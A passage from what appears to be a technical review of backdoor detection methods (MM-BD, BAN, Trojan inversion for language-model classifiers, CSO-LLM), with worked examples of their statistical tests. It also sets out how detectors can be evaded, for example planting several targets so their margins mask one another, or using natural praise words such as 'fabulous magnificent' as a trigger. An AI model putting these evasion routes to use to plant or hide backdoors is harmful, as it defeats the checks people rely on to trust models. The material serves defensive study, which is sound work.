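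Trigger inversion was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger in later phases. This is a judgement about the rounds as a whole, so it doesn't show that inversion can handle several targets or restricted sources. Reese and colleagues also describe where detectors struggled:

- Trigger inversion needed a lot of computation.
- Natural backdoors blurred the line between a flawed model and an attacked one.
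- Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took the teams significant work.
- Large language models accept so many possible inputs, and triggers can be so subtle, that the report calls traditional detection methods computationally infeasible.

Natural backdoors remain a problem with any learned threshold, because a clean model can have a small trigger that works as well as a planted one. More reference models can show how common such triggers are, but not whether an attacker planted a particular one.

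### Margins instead of trigger sizes

MM-BD uses the logits, the raw scores a classifier computes before converting them into probabilities. For each label, it searches for the input that maximizes the gap between that label's logit and the next highest. The search starts from 30 images of random noise and keeps the largest gap, called the maximum margin. MM-BD doesn't reconstruct a trigger or need clean images.

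Wang, Xiang and colleagues expect the target label to have an unusually large margin, because the model sees the same trigger many times in training and overfits to it. They illustrate this with a linear model in which each training image's label leads every other label by at least τ. On a clean image from the source class, the source label leads the target by at least τ. On the triggered copy, the target leads the source label by at least τ, so the trigger alone must shift the difference by at least 2τ. This argument gives a minimum for the target label's margin but no maximum for the margins of the clean labels.

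The method should suit source-specific backdoors, because images from classes the backdoor doesn't affect can't weaken the search. Wang, Xiang and colleagues report that it detects attacks accurately regardless of the number of source classes.

MM-BD's final decision still compares labels with one another, so several targets can mask one another. Its test is much the same as PT-RED's. It fits a gamma distribution to all the margins except the largest, and flags the model if a maximum that large has a probability below 5% under the fitted distribution.

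For example, suppose nine clean labels have margins of 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 13 and 14, and the target has a margin of 30. The probability is practically zero, so MM-BD flags the model. If a second backdoor raises the 14 to 28, the probability is about 2%. If a third raises the 13 to 27, it is about 16%, and the model passes. In a two-class model, only one margin remains for the fit, which isn't enough to determine the two parameters of a gamma distribution, so the test needs a different rule there.

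### Disturbing the model's neurons

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to judging a model without comparing its labels. It slightly changes each neuron's weights, choosing the changes that cause the most errors on clean images. In an all-to-one backdoored model, these changes activate the backdoor, so the errors tend to collect at the target label instead of spreading over many labels as they do in a clean model.

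BAN then divides the features in the model's last hidden layer into those that support correct classification and the rest. It runs the disturbed model using only the rest, which strengthens the backdoor's effect, and flags the model if the misclassification rate is high. It doesn't run a separate search for each label or need a majority of clean labels, but the defender still has to decide what counts as a high rate.

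On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues tested 20 models for each combination of three network types and six conditions, including no attack. BAN classified 97.2% of the models correctly, and Neural Cleanse 60.6%. Neither method flagged any of the 60 clean models.

BAN also flagged all 20 models backdoored with SSDT, a source-specific attack whose trigger varies from image to image. Neural Cleanse flagged none of them. The restricted source classes may not be the reason, because Neural Cleanse also missed all 60 models backdoored with IAD, an attack that varies its trigger but is not source-specific.

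For all-to-all backdoors, Xu and colleagues suggest examining the errors of each class separately. This makes sense because the disturbed model should send images of class 3 to label 4 and images of class 4 to label 5. However, they report only how well the backdoors were removed in these attacks, not whether they were detected. Fine-tuning with the neuron changes reduced the average attack success rate from 89.1% to 1.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images had already reduced it to 7.8%, so these backdoors were fairly easy to remove.

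With two classes, BAN can still calculate a misclassification rate, but it can't use the labels that misclassified images receive as evidence, because every misclassified image of one class must receive the other label, whether or not there is a backdoor.

### Language models used as classifiers

Detectors for language models still compare labels. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) considers models that choose from a fixed set of answers, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The trigger is a phrase, so the method builds candidate phrases one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It penalises words that naturally suggest the answer, because "magnificent" can make a review look positive without any backdoor.

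For each answer, they measure how often the best phrases cause errors and how confident the model is in those errors. They flag an answer if both numbers are unusually large compared with those for the other answers. When there are only two answers, they subtract one answer's numbers from the other's.

This separated five poisoned models from five clean ones on a chart, but without a threshold fixed in advance. The chart shows 20 points, two per model, but each model's second point is its first with the signs reversed. If an attacker planted equally strong backdoors for both answers, the differences would be close to zero.

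In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) flag a model with fewer than five classes if its largest margin exceeds 0.9. The margin is the average probability of the target answer minus that of the correct answer, so it can't exceed 1. With five or more classes, they apply the same kind of test as MM-BD, so several targets could still mask one another.

On a two-class review task, the version that searches for actual words found the correct target in 77 of 80 tests on poisoned models and flagged none of ten clean models. On a seven-class task, it found the target in 38 of 40 tests and flagged one of ten clean models. Without the penalty on natural words, the method found no backdoors in either task and flagged every clean model. Ordinary words can easily bring a clean label to a fixed threshold, which is only useful if clean labels can't reach it.

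CSO-LLM also describes a way to choose some settings without a clean reference model. The defender fine-tunes ten copies of the suspect model on clean examples and plants a known backdoor in ten more, then picks the settings that best distinguish the two groups. But if the suspect model is already backdoored, the copies fine-tuned on clean examples may still contain that backdoor, and correctly detecting it would count as a false alarm.

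An attacker can also exploit the penalty by using natural words as the trigger. CSO-LLM found none of ten backdoors triggered by "fabulous magnificent". Other words of praise also triggered these backdoors, with a median success rate of 42% for 20 words the attacker hadn't chosen. This makes the backdoors easier to notice in use.
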